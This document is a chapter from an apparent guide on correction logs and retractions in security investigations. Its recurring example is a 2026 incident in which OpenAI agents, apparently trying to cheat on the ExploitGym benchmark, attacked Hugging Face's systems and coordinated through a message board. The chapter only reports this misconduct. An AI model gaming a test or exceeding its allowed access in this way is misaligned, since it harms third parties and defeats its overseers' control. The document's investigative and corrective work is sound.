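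AI models can do a first pass through warnings about injection flaws, because Xiong and Zhang's best agent rarely dismissed a real one. They shouldn't make the final decision on weak encryption, or on whether a project's maintainers consider some behaviour acceptable. The maintainers' reasons may be missing from the material the model receives. In Agarwal's review of the C++ standard, several agents confirmed a supposed defect that was a deliberate choice, recorded only in the change history of a proposal.

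A person also needs to read the original text to answer questions about motive and deception. AI can find the relevant passages and suggest explanations, but METR's experience gives little reason to trust the AI's interpretation, particularly when the reviewer is the same model as the agent under investigation.

Any team that lets AI reject findings should recheck a random sample of the rejections. If a model rejects 1,000 warnings and people find no real flaws in a sample of 100, up to about 30 of the rejected warnings could still be real. As with severity levels, the team should sample each kind of flaw separately. Xiong and Zhang's best combination cost about 15 cents per warning, or $1,500 for 10,000, so most of the budget can go to the people who check the rejections.

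## Recording and spreading retractions

By the time a second reviewer overturns a finding, people may already have copied it into a summary, slide or dataset. A *retraction* is an explicit statement that an earlier claim no longer stands, and why. A *correction log* is a dated record of claims that investigators changed or withdrew, and where people had repeated them.

### The fields of a correction log

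METR's misreading of the name PHASEONE can serve as an example. Wijk and colleagues disclosed the mistake in a footnote, which together with their history of the investigation supplies most of a log entry:

| Field | The PHASEONE entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "PHASEONE" refers to a phase in one of the large joint projects |
| Date | First or second visit to OpenAI, 29 July to 6 August 2026 |
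| Evidence at the time | Messages containing the word, and up to about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30 per cent of the attack |
| Evidence that overturned it | Not stated. Probably the fuller transcripts from the third visit, in one of which an agent chooses the name PHASEONE[big] |
| Replacement claim | "PHASEONE" is an agent's name, and usually means PHASEONE[big], the successor to the agent that founded the message board |
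| Kind of change | Corrected |
| Who decided, and when | Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, on or after the third visit, 15 to 16 August |
| Where it was repeated | Not stated. Places to check are the private drafts up to 13 August, the analysis agents' reports and any analysis the team did not rerun |

The last field takes the most work, because a mistake about one word can affect many other claims. PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark where OpenAI redacted part of the name) gave other agents hundreds of assignments. During its active periods it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A reader who took the name for a project phase could easily have missed that one agent was handing out so much of the work. Anyone correcting the mistake should therefore recheck every description of how the agents organised themselves.

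Investigators should fill in the log when they change their minds, because they soon forget the details. Less than four weeks after the first visit, Wijk and colleagues published an account of it that listed several searches they had run on the transcripts, followed by "some other sweeps we no longer recall". They also wrote that an open-ended search for interesting behaviour had produced many claims that did not hold up, but they did not list them. Those claims may still be in the thousand-plus pages that the analysis agents wrote, with nothing to warn the next reader.

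### Correcting, narrowing, withdrawing and leaving unresolved

The entry should also specify what kind of change the investigators made:

- Correcting a claim replaces it with a different one, as with PHASEONE.
- Narrowing a claim keeps only the part that the evidence supports. "The attacker read the customer database" might become "the attacker read one table in it".
- Withdrawing a claim removes it and puts nothing in its place. If investigators withdraw the claim that an intruder copied a file, they haven't shown that the file is safe.
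- Leaving a claim unresolved means recording that the evidence conflicts, and what would settle the question.

The share of impossible tasks in ExploitGym belongs in the last group. Wijk and colleagues cited an estimate of 30 to 40 per cent, which would be roughly 270 to 360 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. The security news site breached.company, summarising the August reports, put the number at 198, or 22 per cent, and added that no model had ever solved them. The two figures may use different definitions of "impossible". Until someone compares the lists task by task, a log should include both figures and mark the question as unresolved.

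*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) labels claims about the attack as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. "Assessed" means that a named source has interpreted the evidence. The labels are useful, but "corrected" describes a claim's history, while the other three describe its present state. The length of the attack, for example, is both corrected and confirmed. A log therefore needs one field for a claim's present state and another for its history.

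### Disputed and rejected CVEs

The CVE programme marks invalid records in its catalogue of vulnerabilities as rejected instead of deleting them. A record might be rejected because it duplicates another or because the person who requested it has withdrawn it. Anyone who finds its number in an old report can still look it up and see that it is invalid. If the record were deleted, that reader might wonder whether they had mistyped the number.

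A disputed tag on a CVE record means someone, often the software's maintainer, disagrees that the issue is a vulnerability. The record stays published, usually with a note about the disagreement, and the CVE programme takes no position on who is right.

curl's Daniel Stenberg described one such dispute in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023). Someone had obtained a CVE for a curl bug that his team had fixed in 2019. If a user asked for an absurdly long delay between retries, the number could overflow and curl might retry much sooner. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores to CVE records, rated this 9.8 out of 10. Stenberg asked the CVE programme to reject the record, but it kept the record and marked it as disputed. The database later lowered the score to 3.3.

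The dispute tag alone would not have corrected the score, because the two are separate pieces of information. A security scanner that had copied the 9.8 would have kept warning about a critical flaw until somebody updated its data.

### How the accounts of the July attack changed

Hugging Face keeps the text of its blog on GitHub, which stores each version of a file. Readers can see when a sentence changed and compare the old wording with the new. Dubach found two such changes to the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July.

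One edit distinguished the length of the recovered campaign, about four and a half days, from the time the attacker spent inside Hugging Face's systems, about two and a half days. Dubach pointed out that the duration determines which logs investigators need and how long they assume data was exposed. If other companies had used the shorter figure to choose which logs to search, they could have missed the preparations on 9 and 10 July.

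The other edit, on 30 July, changed the description of the outside sandbox that the agents used as a staging ground. Readers can check the change without GitHub because two bloggers quoted different versions of the passage. Willison copied the earlier wording, which said the sandbox was "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", and Schneier copied the later wording, "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider".

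The few added words mattered to Modal, the cloud company in question, because a reader of the original wording could have suspected that the attacker had compromised Modal's own platform. Hugging Face had not named Modal in that passage, but Willison identified it. Two days before the edit, Willison (2026) also quoted Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, who had told Reuters that a customer had left a sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that the attacker had not compromised Modal's platform.

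In the same edit, according to Dubach, Hugging Face made clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the sandbox and labelled it CyberGym, although it had an access point that the real CyberGym doesn't provide. Hugging Face also narrowed its claim about the five customer datasets. It had called them answer keys, and now wrote only that they appeared to be connected with the benchmarks.

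All of this is public, but a reader has to know where to look. The top of Hugging Face's timeline has the publication date and a link to GitHub, but no list of changes. A short dated note there would have reached many more people than the version history.

By late November 2026, nobody had updated Hugging Face's original disclosure of 16 July. It still stated that the model behind the attack was unknown, four months after OpenAI had identified two of its own models. It also stated that Hugging Face was assessing whether the attack had affected customer data, a question the timeline had answered. Both statements were true when published, so the disclosure needs a line at the top linking to the timeline rather than a retraction.

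OpenAI mostly added to what it had first reported. Fortune described a seven-point update to the company's post of 21 July, and Dubach noted that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Additions like these are useful, but readers can't tell from them whether any of the original text is now wrong.

OpenAI was less helpful when it disputed a Reuters report that it had failed to connect its agent with the attack until several days afterwards. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, so nobody could use the reply to correct the article. In its own technical report, OpenAI later dated the discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended, which supports Reuters' main point.

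METR published the fullest history of how its understanding changed. In an appendix, Wijk and colleagues described the three visits and the drafts they sent to OpenAI, explaining what data had arrived and what they still couldn't conclude. By 7 August, for example, they had identified the main categories of messages but were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was.

This history helps readers judge how much the conclusions depended on the later data. But it is organised by visit, so a reader checking one claim has to search the appendix and footnotes to find out whether it changed. The earlier drafts went only to OpenAI, so outsiders can't compare them with the final report.

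### Two cases from November 2025

Anthropic corrected a small but important error in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its post about an operation in which, by its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The original post of 13 November stated that the AI had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, and added a dated note with both wordings.

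"Thousands per second" means at least 2,000, so if "multiple" means between 2 and 10, the original rate was at least 200 times too high. Defenders would recognize 2,000 requests a second as a flood, but could mistake a few for ordinary automated traffic. Anthropic's note showed anyone who had repeated the figure exactly what to change, but did not explain how the mistake had happened.

The other case involved a claim that about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until they pay, used AI. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security, based the figure on about 2,800 attacks. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. He noted that it also included Emotet, malware that he said had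 not existed for years.

The paper then disappeared from MIT Sloan's website. The Register reported in early November that a placeholder had replaced it, with a note that the authors were updating the paper after recent reviews. Michael Siegel, a co-author, told The Register that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that researchers should find a way to measure this and that companies could prepare. His summary didn't include the 80 per cent figure.

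Removing the paper stopped new readers from finding the claim there, but the placeholder was not a retraction because it did not identify the claim or give a specific reason for withdrawing it. Readers could not tell whether the authors had misclassified the attacks, defined AI use too broadly or still believed the number. MIT Sloan had repeated the figure in an article on its website in September, and others had repeated it too. None of them could cite a statement by the authors that it was wrong. Leaving the paper online with a warning at the top would have let readers check Beaumont's objections against the text.

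### Why silent edits fail

A silent edit reaches only people who read the page after the change. Those who read the old version have no reason to return, and experiments suggest that many would keep using the old information even if they heard about the correction.

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert tested whether people keep using information after it has been corrected. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Participants still cited the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire, such as what had caused the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

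False information usually has only a small effect on people after it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining correlation of −0.05, where 0 would mean that the corrections had worked completely. The result was only just statistically significant.

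Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, people had heard it several times or the correction came late. All three are common when a company publishes an incident report and journalists repeat it. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim, so Hugging Face was better placed than Modal to correct its wording about Modal.

Participants in these studies read an explicit correction, but in practice many people never see one, as research on retracted scientific papers shows. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 722 passages, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other citing authors had probably finished their papers before the retraction appeared, so they could not have seen the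 notice in time.

That excuse doesn't work for long delays. In *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report, 11 years after it was retracted for falsifying data* (2020), Schneider and three colleagues followed citations of a trial report that its journal had retracted in 2008. Of the 112 later citations they could examine, 107 didn't mention the retraction. Of those 107, 44 described the trial in detail, so their readers may have learned its false results without opening the original paper.

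Websites that covered the July attack also varied in how well they corrected themselves. The security company SecureLayer7 opened its second article by correcting its first, which had implied that OpenAI created ExploitGym. In fact, researchers led by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it with other academic and industry partners. People who read only the first article might never see the correction.

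breached.company was also open about its mistakes. After the August reports came out, it published a list of three corrections to the story "most outlets ran — including ours". But the new article introduced other errors. It called ExploitGym "OpenAI's cyber-capability benchmark", and it wrote that nobody had known in July that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, although Fortune had reported this on 21 July. The article also described the four main accounts as independent, even though OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, according to Fortune. A correction needs the same checking as the claim it replaces.

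### Language models and retracted claims

Language models can also spread retracted claims. For *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues chose 217 high-profile studies that had been retracted or had other serious problems. They asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to assess the quality of each study 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the studies received fairly high scores.

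The researchers also took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two thirds of the time. Some of these claims could still be true, because a retraction doesn't mean that every statement in the paper is false. But the model gave a positive answer for at least one claim that other research had disproved more than a decade earlier.

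Newer models that search the web may do better, but only if they find the correction. A model searching in late November might have retrieved Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure, which said that nobody knew which model was behind the attack, but none of the later accounts. It could then have repeated the disclosure accurately and still misled the user.

Investigators can use the log's list of copies to see where to send a correction. They should put a notice at the top of the original page, keep its web address working and contact anyone who has repeated the claim. They can find unrecorded copies by searching for a distinctive phrase, such as "thousands of requests per second". If the claim went into a dataset, they should release a new version and list the figures that used the old one. They should also give the log to any analysis agent that will read earlier reports, or the agent may repeat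 the error in its next summary.

### When to publish an abandoned theory

Some investigators avoid publishing abandoned theories because they worry that readers will remember the theory and forget that it was wrong. In *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (2017), Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky found that corrections to fictional news reports worked better when they explicitly repeated the false claim than when they avoided it. This supports stating the old claim once, next to its replacement, when readers have already seen it. It doesn't show that investigators should announce theories nobody outside the team has heard.

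Publishing a mistaken theory that was only held privately can still be worthwhile if other people are likely to make the same mistake. METR's misreading of PHASEONE may never have appeared in public, but anyone studying the traces that the agents left online could misread the name in the same way. Similarly, if OpenAI explained why its abandoned theory about the Artifactory outage on 4 July had seemed convincing, other security teams could watch for the same misleading signs.

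The strongest reason for caution is that investigators can harm people and companies by wrongly suspecting them. If an accusation was public, the correction should name the accused and be at least as prominent as the accusation, since a vague correction won't clear anyone. This also applies when the original report left out the name, as Hugging Face's did with Modal, but readers have worked out who it meant.

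If the suspicion stayed inside the team, publishing the account owner's name would do new harm. The team could write, without the name, that it had suspected a stolen password and that the sign-in records ruled this out. In a small company even that might identify someone, and then the entry should stay private. A second reviewer still needs to see it, because the team may have relied on the mistaken suspicion when deciding which logs to collect and which to let expire.
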